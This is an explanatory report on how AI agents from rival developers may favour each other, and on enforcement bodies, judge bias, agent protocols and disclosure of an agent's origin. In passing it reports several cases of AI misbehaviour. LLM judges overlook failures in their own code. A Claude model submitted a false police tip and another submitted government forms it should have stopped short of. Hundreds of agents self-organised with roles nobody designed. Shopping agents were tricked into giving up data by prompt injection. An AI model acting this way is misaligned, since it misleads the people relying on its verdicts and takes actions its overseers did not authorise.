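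The main model also assumes that observers are honest. In a separate calculation, Radzvilavicius and colleagues consider observers who live on a public tax and lose that income if caught taking a bribe. They conclude that an observer with income I and a chance d of being caught will refuse a bribe B if (1 − d)B < I. This seems too optimistic, because an observer who escapes detection keeps the income as well as the bribe. Allowing for that, the condition is (1 − d)B < dI. If the income is $10,000 and one bribe in five is detected, the observer refuses bribes below $2,500, whereas the original condition puts the limit at $12,500.

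Agents could also combine the body's verdicts with their own experience. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, simulated 100 agents that combined their own experience with gossip. Some agents listened only to their friends, while others also trusted the enemies of their enemies. When agents put others' opinions first, the population repeatedly split into camps, agents that never helped took over, and cooperation collapsed. When agents put their own experience first, these takeovers were rare, but cooperation was rare too. Cooperation became widespread and stable when one favourable signal, from either source, was usually enough for an agent to help. In that case, agents that listened only to friends dominated.

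Nobody in this simulation had access to an institution's mark, so the result doesn't show that such a mark would fail. It is evidence against a body that merely adds up what developers think of each other, since P's agents might then trust a seller because R's agents dislike it. It also gives some support to letting a buyer who has had ten good orders from a seller keep dealing with that seller after one adverse verdict.

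### Funding, appointments and case files

If one developer pays 40% of the enforcement body's budget, that developer can threaten to leave whenever it loses a case. A small levy on every transaction, fixed several years ahead, would weaken that threat. A simple test is whether the body could lose its largest funder and still hear all of that year's cases.

No developer should choose or dismiss the people who hear its cases. Developers could each strike a few names from a common list, and the body could draw panels at random from the rest. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, gives an example that would break the first rule. A company's agent blocks a €340,000 payment, and the intended recipient complains. The three-member human panel includes a neutral examiner, but also a compliance officer from the company that received the complaint.

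Case files should identify agents by pseudonym, so someone outside the panel has to keep the list that matches pseudonyms to agents. If the panel needs a technical fact, such as whether a model version misreads a certain message format, a clerk can supply it without naming the developer.

The body should also make mistakes at the same rate for every developer. Its penalty rates can differ, because if R's sellers cheat more often than P's, a fair body will penalise them more often. But if 200 honest agents from each developer are accused, and the body penalises six of P's and 18 of R's, an accused honest agent from R is three times as likely to be penalised (9% against 3%). Auditors should also compare how often the body clears cheats from each developer. They can't work out either error rate from the verdicts alone, so they need cases with known answers, such as test orders they placed themselves.

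Published reasons let R check whether the body excused P's seller for the same late delivery a month earlier. *Governance by Design* (2026), another proposal for agent societies, includes a registry of precedents, penalties that increase in steps, and appeals. Appeals should go to people who had no part in the first decision. If R's appeals succeed far more often than P's, the original panels may be biased against R.

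### Can language models judge disputes fairly?

Human panels can't hear every dispute over a $170 chair, so the body would probably rely on language models for routine cases. A model may side with its own family more often because that family writes better answers, so comparing how often it sides with each family isn't enough to show bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the writer the same and changing the judge. Open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families made 9,312 judgements comparing answers from all four families.

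All four judges favoured answers from their own model family: Yi and Qwen by 7.6 percentage points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4. The Yi judge looked impartial because it gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the possible support. Those answers were the weakest, however, and the other three judges gave them only 42.1%. The judges found text from their own family more predictable, and the effect of shared family shrank by 61% when the researchers adjusted for this. Predictability may not be the cause, but if it is, deleting names from a case file won't remove the preference.

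Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared newer judges with human voters on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The judges didn't see which systems had written them. The table shows how much more each judge favoured its own developer's systems than other developers' systems, relative to the human votes:

| Judge | Preference for its own developer, in points |
|---|---|
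| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −3.9 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.6 |

The voters may have been wrong in some of these cases, so the figures measure how far the judges departed from popular taste, not from the truth. Still, they show why it isn't enough to exclude judges that belong to the parties' own families. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 points higher than voters did, so it would be a poor choice to judge a dispute between Anthropic's agents and Google's.

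Other studies find that the preference varies by judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family preference in GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 judges. So the body would have to test each judge on the kind of case that judge will decide.

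Clear criteria don't eliminate favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass tests whose results the researchers already knew. Most models were more likely to overlook failures in their own code than in code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook them in its own code, although it was right on 97% of the tests overall. Where ordinary software can check a fact, such as a delivery date, the enforcement body should use it instead of a language model.

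Mixed panels help to some extent. In another of their experiments, on whether answers followed instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, explains why adding judges does so little for accuracy. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

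k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine judges from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 on a language-reasoning task, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. Even their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. A panel can still balance opposing family preferences when its members share other errors, but unanimity among its members is weaker evidence than it looks.

The choice of judges also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge shared a model family with one side, the panel reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. The body should therefore include judges from both sides' families or from neither. It also shouldn't let the parties' agents pick the judge, since Claude Code almost always picked Claude. For serious penalties, it could require two judges from different developers to agree. A second judge from the same family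 would be a weaker safeguard, because *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that same-family checks corrected only part of a judge's bias.

The order of the evidence can matter more than model family. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* picked a different winner in 55% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A model should judge each dispute twice, with a different side first each time, and pass the case to a person if its verdict changes.

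### Submitting the same case twice

An auditor can test the whole body, whether its judges are people or models, with a paired audit. The auditor writes a realistic case and submits it twice, changing only the accused seller's developer from P to R. Different human panels should hear the two versions so that nobody recognises the case, and an AI judge should receive each version in a new session.

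Because the facts are identical, any consistent difference is bias. The auditor has to decide how small a difference is worth finding. A limit of five percentage points seems reasonable because it is below the average family preference of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues measured. It would, however, miss a preference as small as Llama's.

Some verdicts will change by chance. When Han and Kim ran the same comparisons three times, their judges gave three identical verdicts in 81% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge. Let D be the share of pairs in which the verdict changes, and d the share in which only R's version leads to a penalty minus the share in which only P's does. To have an 80% chance of detecting d at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

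(1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

pairs. This gives:

| Difference to detect | Pairs needed if 10% of verdicts change | Pairs needed if 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,742 |
| 5 points | 312 | 626 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 |

Suppose the auditor submits 626 pairs and the verdict changes in 125 of them. In 78, the body penalises only the seller with R's label, and in 47 only the one with P's. The difference is five percentage points, and a neutral body would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The true bias could plausibly be from 1.5 to 8.4 points. If the 125 changes had split almost evenly, the plausible range would have been about -3.5 to 3.5 points, which would rule out a five-point bias. Comparing unrelated cases would take many more of them. If the body penalises 30% of one developer's agents and 35% of the other's, the auditor would need about 1,400 cases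 from each developer to detect the difference, and would still have to show that the cases were equally serious.

Four developers make six pairings, so testing each at the 5% level would give a neutral body up to a 30% chance of failing at least one test. The auditor should use a stricter level for each. Swapping labels also can't reveal a preference for familiar prose. To detect that, the auditor needs a second set of pairs with the labels hidden, in which the seller's statement presents the same facts once in the style of P's agents and once in the style of R's.

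### When the enforcer is also a competitor

Browser makers have long enforced rules against companies they compete with. A secure website proves its identity with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority, and each browser has a list of authorities to trust. If Chrome drops an authority, visitors to sites that use its certificates may see warnings. Google, which makes Chrome, announced that it would also run its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services (Google, 2017). TechTarget's *Google creates its own root certificate authority* reported that experts saw possible conflicts of interest.

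Google has used its power over other certificate authorities several times. In 2017 it proposed gradually withdrawing trust from certificates issued by Symantec. According to eWEEK's *Google threatens to distrust Symantec SSL/TLS certificates*, Symantec complained that Google had "singled out" its authority over an incident that involved several authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* describes a similar decision in May 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. In July 2026, Firmaprofesional reported that Chrome had notified it of six certificates that broke a rule. Firmaprofesional found a seventh itself, and Chrome set 30 September as the cut-off for trusting new certificates from that part of the company's business.

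Several things limit what Google can do. Under its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), authorities must follow common requirements that an industry forum agrees by consensus. No single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to them, though Google can add stricter rules of its own. Sleevi (2020), writing for Google in *Announcing the Chrome Root Program*, said that authorities would face public discussion before Chrome included them and would have to publish reports when something went wrong. Sleevi also gave up a formal role in the equivalent programme at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to avoid confusion about who made its decisions.

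Google's sanctions also have limits. When Chrome phases out a certificate authority, it normally keeps trusting certificates issued before the cut-off until they expire. Users and companies can also override such a decision on their own machines, according to Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*.

Perhaps the strongest restraint is that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft run their own root programmes, and Google's certificate authority needs their trust too. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* removed some permissions from Google's and Amazon's certificates. This was routine maintenance, not a punishment, but it shows that Google is subject to a rival's rules.

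Google would still fail some of the tests above. It reserves the right to act at its "sole discretion", and Chrome's own leadership settles disputes. These cases also don't show whether Google would treat its own certificate authority as harshly as it treated Symantec's. For agents, how much rivals restrain a developer would depend on how many of them run large marketplaces. If P, Q and R all did, P would have reason to treat R's agents fairly, because P's own agents would need R's approval to enter R's marketplace. P would have much less reason to do so if it ran the only large marketplace.

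### One central body or many enforcers

A single body for all developers would hold alone the kind of power that browser makers share among themselves. If one developer gained control of it, a rival could lose access to every market at once. To reduce this risk, one group could write the rules, another could hear cases, and a third could run the paired audits. Suspensions could also expire unless a new panel renewed them.

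Cost and delay are easier to reduce. The panel in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* has 72 hours to decide, which may suit a dispute over a €340,000 payment but not one over a chair. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes automated arbitration, in which a system retrieves the agents' records, checks that nobody has altered them, and enforces the outcome through software on a blockchain. Unaltered records can still contain false statements, so people would have to hear some appeals. If an automated ruling costs 50 cents, a human one costs $300, and 2% of cases go to appeal, the average cost is $6.50 a case.

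Developers could also do without a central body. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations agree in advance how to settle disputes, so that cases don't stall when each side insists that its agent acted correctly. This suits regular partners better than strangers in an open market. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the agents that deal with an offender punish it themselves. Once someone has verified a breach, each agent restricts the offender's standing in proportion to the breach and restores it after the offender puts things right. This avoids a single powerful punisher, but someone neutral still has to verify the breach. P's agents might also punish another P-built agent more lightly than one from R, which would bring the favouritism back.

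These designs for agents are still proposals, and no court neutral between AI developers seems to be operating yet. The nearest thing to a working enforcer is the European Commission, which ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp on the same free terms as before. The Commission doesn't compete with any of the companies involved, but its order came about eight months after Meta announced it would ban the rivals. A regulator like this can deal with a platform that shuts out its rivals, but it would be far too slow for everyday disputes between agents.

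## Do common protocols and open access reduce favouritism?

Common protocols probably reduce favouritism that results from technical incompatibility, but a developer can adopt one and still rank its own agents first or refuse rivals access. Access rules address such refusals more directly, and European regulators have begun to impose them on platforms that carry AI assistants.

### One order under two protocols

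A protocol is a set of shared rules for exchanging messages. It can standardise how agents find each other, describe their abilities, format their messages, prove that they may act, and pay. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers all of these except payment. None of its 11 core operations is for moving money, so two companies need an extension or a separate system to do that. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as a stock database.

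Suppose P's purchasing agent wants twenty chairs from a seller that uses R's agent. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the order could go like this:

1. The purchasing agent downloads the seller's agent card, a file that lists the agent's skills, the address for requests and the type of login it requires.
2. The buyer gets a login credential from the seller outside the protocol, and the purchasing agent attaches it to every request.
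3. The purchasing agent sends a message asking for a quote. R's agent opens a task, gives it an ID and marks it as "working".
4. R's agent checks the warehouse through MCP. It sends a single request with the name of the tool and the item it wants, and the warehouse's server returns the number in stock.
5. R's agent still needs a delivery date, so it marks the task as "input required" and asks for one. The purchasing agent replies under the same task ID.
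6. R's agent marks the task as "completed" and attaches the quote as an artifact, the protocol's term for a finished result.

Neither agent has to show its instructions, tools or reasoning to the other. The purchasing agent doesn't need to be told which model R's agent runs on or that it used MCP.

### How a shared format could help

The most direct benefit is that P's agents no longer gain a practical advantage by dealing with each other. If a shared format ends the misread orders, the purchasing agent can no longer justify paying $2 a chair to avoid them.

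This is an inference, and the nearest evidence concerns software kits, not messages between agents. Claude Code kept choosing Anthropic's kit, probably in part because its wrapper includes instructions for that kit. This suggests that technical support affects which supplier an agent picks.

A common protocol also makes switching cheaper. Ten developers would need 45 private links to connect every pair, but only ten implementations of a common protocol. Suppose that connecting to R's agent costs a buyer $400 and R's seller charges $5 less per chair. The buyer has to order 80 chairs to recover the cost. If the protocol cuts the cost to $40, eight chairs are enough, so a single order of twenty justifies the switch. But an agent may ignore these savings. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured recipients labelled Opus even when there was no technical barrier to dealing with the others.

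More dealings between companies might then weaken favouritism over time. This effect has the most experimental support, from Chen's tests on agents and Gross and colleagues' experiment with people, though neither involved protocols. Chen's agents copied favouritism as well as generosity, so a protocol that brings agents together will help only if their early dealings are fair.

A shared format can also reduce how much an agent loses by helping. In the earlier example of agents that reason from similarity, a common format for warnings would lead them to help other developers' agents if it cut that loss from 2 points to below 1.5.

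A company could test the first of these effects directly by having its purchasing agent choose between the same sellers twice, first with each developer's private format and then with a common one, with prices, records and origin labels unchanged. If the agent's premium for its own developer's sellers falls by no more than the cost of the misread orders, the protocol has removed only the fair part of the preference, and the favouritism remains.

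### What an agent card reveals

The designers of a protocol also influence whether agents can see each other's origin. Several fields on an A2A card can reveal it:

| Field | Required? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | No, but a card that includes it must give an organisation's name and website | The company offering the agent |
| Address for requests | Yes | The owner of the web domain |
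| Name, description and version | Yes | A company or product name, if the developer includes one |
| Skills | Yes | The agent's abilities, and perhaps its developer's usual wording |
| Extensions | No | The company that designed an extension, through its identifier |
| Signature, icon and documentation link | No | A company's signing key, logo or website |

The card has no field for the base model. If the provider is the furniture shop that offers the agent, the card might not show that R built it.

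An agent can describe its abilities without naming its provider. The A2A specification includes a sample card for a research assistant that has no provider field. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a trimmed version for one of Google's own products, includes only the name, description, addresses, version and skills. But developers often copy examples, and sample code from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts shared agent software, fills in the provider.

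Leaving the provider field blank won't hide much if the request address contains R's domain. A marketplace could solve this with another A2A field, the "tenant", which lets many agents share one address. The tenant can be any string, so the marketplace could receive every request itself and forward those marked "4071" to the right seller. It would also have to issue and sign new cards, because changing a card invalidates the developer's signature.

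The version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) published on 28 July makes the agent's own software more visible. An application should now state its name and version in every request, and the server should identify itself in every result. In the previous version, the application gave its name once, when it opened a session, as the protocol's before-and-after example shows. Including the name in each tool call makes it easier to trace an action to the application behind it, but also easier for a server to treat one company's application worse than another's.

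These identifications are only recommended, so an application can leave out its name and still follow the protocol. Some websites want identification to be mandatory, and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is partly about whether a shopping agent has to identify itself.

### Following the protocol and still favouring one's own

A2A gives agents a common way to read each other's cards, but doesn't specify which cards an agent reads first. Suppose P runs a directory of 40 sellers and lists its own customers at the top. If the purchasing agent asks only the first three for quotes, it never learns that R's seller would have charged $160. P could get the same result by putting a default list of sellers in the wrapper, even if every agent followed A2A.

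P's agents can also refuse R's without breaking the rules. Under A2A, each agent has to check who is making a request, but its owner decides what the requester may do. An agent can mark a task as "rejected" without giving a reason. To detect favouritism, a marketplace would have to require reasons and compare rejection rates by origin.

A developer could also favour its own agents less visibly, through extensions, which are features that developers add to A2A. If a developer marks an extension as required, its agent must return an error to any agent that asks to proceed without it. P could put its compact order format in a required extension and publish no instructions for it. Its agents would formally comply with A2A but could understand only each other. If P made the extension optional, R's agents could still place orders, but P's might get faster or more accurate service. A marketplace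 could prevent both problems by admitting only extensions with public, free documentation.

Some companies may also announce a protocol without implementing it correctly. API Evangelist (2026) counted 65 organisations that had published an agent card, but a program following the standard could read only ten of the cards. The report is AI-generated, so its exact figures may be unreliable, but a buyer can check whether a company's implementation works by trying to place a small order.

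### When regulators require access

WhatsApp already had a common interface for businesses when Meta barred rival AI assistants from it in October 2025. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December, and the European Commission opened its own investigation the same month. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that interim measures might be necessary. Meta introduced a fee in March, then offered a month of free access before receiving the Commission's order on 9 June, according to Hancock in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

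The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that its fee had restored meaningful access, MLex reported. Meta also complained that the order was unfair, calling it "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for the same product (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, replied in effect that Meta had set the fee too high for competitors to sustain.

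A fee can exclude rivals as effectively as a ban. If P's marketplace charges R's seller $15 a chair and its own sellers nothing, R's $160 quote becomes $175, and a purchasing agent that picks the lower price will buy from a P-built seller at $170. Free access avoids this problem but makes someone else pay for the service. A fee that covers the platform's costs and is also charged to its own agents' accounts would solve both problems.

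Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. The Commission's order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* discusses the IMS Health case of 2001, in which the court suspended similar measures. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October and was still investigating. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

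A second set of duties applies before anyone complains. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for very large platforms, obliges Google to give other developers free and effective access to features of its Android operating system. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), published on 16 July, explains how this applies to AI assistants. Users will be able to summon a rival assistant by voice, as they now summon Google's, and let it act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi. The Commission expects users to benefit from July 2027.

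Google will still control some of the access that rival assistants get. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, identifies five features that a rival's assistant can use only after Google, or an authority Google approves, has certified it. Two of these, reading data from other apps and operating the screen for the user, are among the features a rival needs most. Google can also suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users, and it appoints the body that hears appeals.

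Outsiders can't easily check whether an assistant meets the conditions for certification, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google will also be assessing assistants whose main competitor is its own. According to the analysis, the Commission had earlier told Apple that a platform can't choose which rivals benefit from access. There is a reasonable case for treating assistants differently, since one that can operate every app on a phone could do more damage than a pair of headphones. But the procedure would be fairer if Google's Gemini went through the same tests and appeals went to a body that Google doesn't appoint.

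These duties don't yet apply to the chair market. They open a messaging service and a phone's operating system to assistants, but they don't require purchasing agents to treat other developers' sellers fairly. The Digital Markets Act covers only platforms that the Commission has designated, and the order against Meta relies on Meta's apparent dominance. A medium-sized marketplace that admitted only P's agents would probably be covered by neither.

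### Who writes the protocols?

Both protocols began at companies that also sell AI models. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Google launched A2A in 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic contributed MCP. The new foundation's board decides on budgets and membership, while each project's maintainers keep control of technical decisions.

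This makes it harder for the original developer to close a protocol or charge rivals for it, but large developers can still influence what goes into it. They can pay engineers to work on the standard full time, propose changes that suit their existing products, and release software that supports a new version on the day it comes out.

Frequent protocol changes can also favour large companies. The Agentic AI Foundation lists several changes to A2A between 2025 and version 1.0: the card's standard location moved, the main operations got new names, and a list of addresses replaced the single one. MCP's July 2026 version dropped the exchange that used to open every session. If adapting to a new version costs $20,000, that is $10 per customer for a developer with 2,000 customers and $1,000 per customer for one with 20.

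It's less clear that small developers are the ones falling behind in practice. In API Evangelist's count, the ten organisations with readable cards scored lower for software interface maturity than 41 that got the card wrong. This doesn't suggest that established companies had an easy advantage, though maturity isn't the same as size.

Under A2A's rules, a renamed field should keep its old name as an alternative until the next major version, which helps everyone keep up. The maintainers could go further and accept a new feature only after two unrelated developers have built it and used it to exchange messages. That would stop P from turning its private format into the standard before anyone else could use it. They could also publish each maintainer's employer, so that outsiders can see whether a company's staff approve most of its proposals.

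Governments have played a smaller role so far. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST could give developers a neutral place to agree on a format, but its standards are generally voluntary, so they wouldn't force P to admit R's agents.

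### What openness costs

Open access also lets in dishonest agents, some of which could use prompt injection to get payment details from the purchasing agent. A2A requires encryption and a check on every request, which helps establish who sent a message but doesn't make its contents safe. A closed market looks safer because P can vet everyone in it.

That protection is weaker than it looks, because a P-built seller can also be dishonest or pass on a malicious message from elsewhere. A purchasing agent needs the same precautions with every seller, such as a spending limit and no access to stored card numbers. With those in place, admitting R's agents adds less risk. If P still wants an entry test, it should test its own agents too.

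Common software can also spread a fault more widely. Suppose four developers of equal size each write their own software for exchanging messages, and each version has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, flaws affect 10% of agents a year, and if they arise independently, the chance that all four developers have one in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If all four share one version with the same 10% chance of a flaw, the average is still 10%, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that the whole market fails together, leaving nobody to take over the orders.

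Shared software may be less likely to have a flaw, because more people inspect it. If sharing halves the risk to 5%, it also halves the average damage, though the failures still happen all at once. Developers can limit these simultaneous failures by sharing the protocol but not the code. A2A already has separate software libraries in six programming languages, so a programming error in one needn't affect the others. An error in the protocol's rules would affect them all, so a marketplace should keep a simple fallback, such as an order form that a person can fill in.

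A common format may also be worse than the one it replaces. If P's compact format causes fewer errors than A2A's standard messages, forbidding it would make P's customers worse off without helping R's. Publishing it as an optional extension would let R's agents use it too, but P would lose some of the reward for inventing it and might invest less in the next one. A marketplace could require P to publish a new format only after a few months, which would preserve some of that reward but let P's agents favour each other in the meantime.

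## Can origin be hidden from peers and still be known to those who hold agents to account?

An agent's origin can be hidden from its peers and still be traceable, at least in a marketplace that registers every agent before it trades. Other agents see only a pseudonym, while someone else keeps a record of who made each agent and reveals it when a buyer proves harm. This is much harder on the open web, where nobody registers agents and an agent usually has to name its developer to everyone or to no one.

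### What tracing an agent makes possible

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there saying it might have information about a case. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip had ended up in spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's own report on the case, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also describes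 a model that submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting.

If the form had carried an identifier that led back to Anthropic, the police could have contacted the company the same day. The identifier would not necessarily have sped up detection, because the police had no reason to investigate a tip in their spam folder. A visible note that an AI had filled in the form might have helped more with detection. The agent was part of Anthropic's own testing, so a scheme that covered only commercial agents would have missed it. If the site had deleted its records after 60 days, nobody could have matched the tip to an identifier by the time Anthropic got in touch.

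Tracing also helps decide who should pay. If a seller's agent invents a delivery date, the cause could be the shop's instructions, the wrapper or the base model. The buyer can't tell which it was from the agent's messages. Someone who knows the agent's origin can check whether other agents with the same wrapper or model have the same fault.

Recalls depend on the same information. Suppose a flaw in one model version lets attackers steal payment details, and 40 of the 200 sellers in the chair market use that version. If each suspended seller loses $300 in sales a day, suspending those 40 costs $12,000 a day. A marketplace that doesn't know which sellers are affected has to either suspend all 200, which costs $60,000 a day, or leave buyers exposed.

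A marketplace that sees only pseudonyms may also miss a shared fault, because 12 complaints about 12 different sellers look like 12 separate problems. If nine of those sellers run on a model version that only a fifth of sellers use, coincidence is a poor explanation, since it would produce a cluster that large only about once in 16,000 times.

Collusion is similar. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident, investigated by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board. The agents gave one another roles and tasks that nobody had designed. Anyone investigating such a group in a marketplace would want to know whether its members came from one developer, since that developer could stop them all with one update.

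### When identifying an agent lets a platform exclude it

The best argument against compulsory disclosure comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed both rules could browse products but couldn't log in to buy them.

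A browser normally identifies itself to websites through a short text called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Amazon detected the assistant anyway in August 2025 and restricted it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the restriction.

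Amazon has several arguments for identification. Kaba writes that it lets a store monitor agents and restrict those that put customers' data at risk, and cites reports that attackers could trick Comet into giving up data. A store that knows whose agent is causing trouble can also contact the developer, whereas Amazon had to spend money tracking Comet down. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept that some don't want to take part.

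Perplexity replied that an assistant acts for its user, with the user's own permissions, and that a website should not be able to distinguish the assistant from the user. On this view, a company has no more right to turn customers away because of their AI assistant than because of their browser. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity called Amazon's demands "litigious bullying" that blocked users' choice.

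In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts, but the appeals court paused the order a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), filed on behalf of groups that included Mozilla and the AI research organisation EleutherAI, asked the appeals court to reverse the order. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also opposed Amazon's broad reading of the law.

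On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the order. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking that punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses Amazon's site. Ropes & Gray points out that the ruling depended on how Perplexity built Comet, because the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers did not. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers.

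Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners should set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (MLex, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left its earlier decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

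The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide their origin. The court expressly declined to create a general legal regime for AI agents, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but the law professor Eric Goldman adds in the same post that it leaves users' legal exposure unclear. If the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might pursue the user instead of the company that designed the agent to avoid detection.

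Concealment hasn't reliably protected agents from exclusion either. In September, Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon could evidently recognise Muse well enough to show Muse's users a warning.

Amazon's security argument is a good reason to know whose agent is shopping. Refusing Comet while it has a known flaw would be justified discrimination. But security is a much weaker reason to bar identified agents from making purchases in general, especially since Amazon has its own shopping assistant. The case would be easier to settle if agents had to tell the store who made them, and the store could refuse them only under a published rule that its own assistant also had to meet.

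### Who sees the origin, when and in how much detail

Amazon and Perplexity are arguing about whether an agent should be identifiable at all. In practice, a designer has to decide who sees the origin, when they see it and how detailed it is. In the chair market, the people and agents involved need quite different things:

| Who | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | The seller's record, whether it has insurance, and whether it is under recall | Before the deal |
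| Office manager | The name of the shop | With the invoice |
| Registry operator | Which agents share a developer or base model | Whenever it weighs ratings |
| Enforcement panel | The facts of the case, under pseudonyms | During a dispute |
| Company that runs a recall | The wrapper and model version of each agent | As soon as someone finds a fault |
| Auditor | Complaint and penalty rates for each developer | At regular intervals |

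Neither the purchasing agent nor the registry operator needs the developer's name for any of this. A code such as "developer 17" is enough to show the operator which agents share a developer.

Five schemes combine the three decisions in different ways:

| Scheme | Effect on favouritism | After a fraud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Agents can act on the label from the first meeting | Anyone can identify the developer | Rivals and platforms can exclude a developer's agents |
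| Full anonymity | Agents have only style and content to go on | Nobody can identify the developer | A cheat can return at once |
| Disclosure to the orchestrator only | Agents see pseudonyms | The operator looks up the developer | The operator can look at any time, for any reason |
| Disclosure after the deal | Agents can't act on the label in their first deal | The buyer can identify the developer | Agents remember the label in later deals |
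| Pseudonym that opens on proof of harm | Agents see pseudonyms | Key holders reveal the developer | The key holders may be biased, slow or hacked |

Full anonymity protects dishonest developers as well as small ones, and would make most of the earlier remedies unworkable. For example, a registry can't limit praise between agents from the same developer if nobody knows which agents those are.

Disclosing an agent's origin after the deal works only if the agents won't meet again. If the purchasing agent learns after its first order that P built seller 4071's agent, it can, like Chen's agents, remember this and act on it in the second. The marketplace could send the information to the office manager instead, but many purchasing agents can read their user's email.

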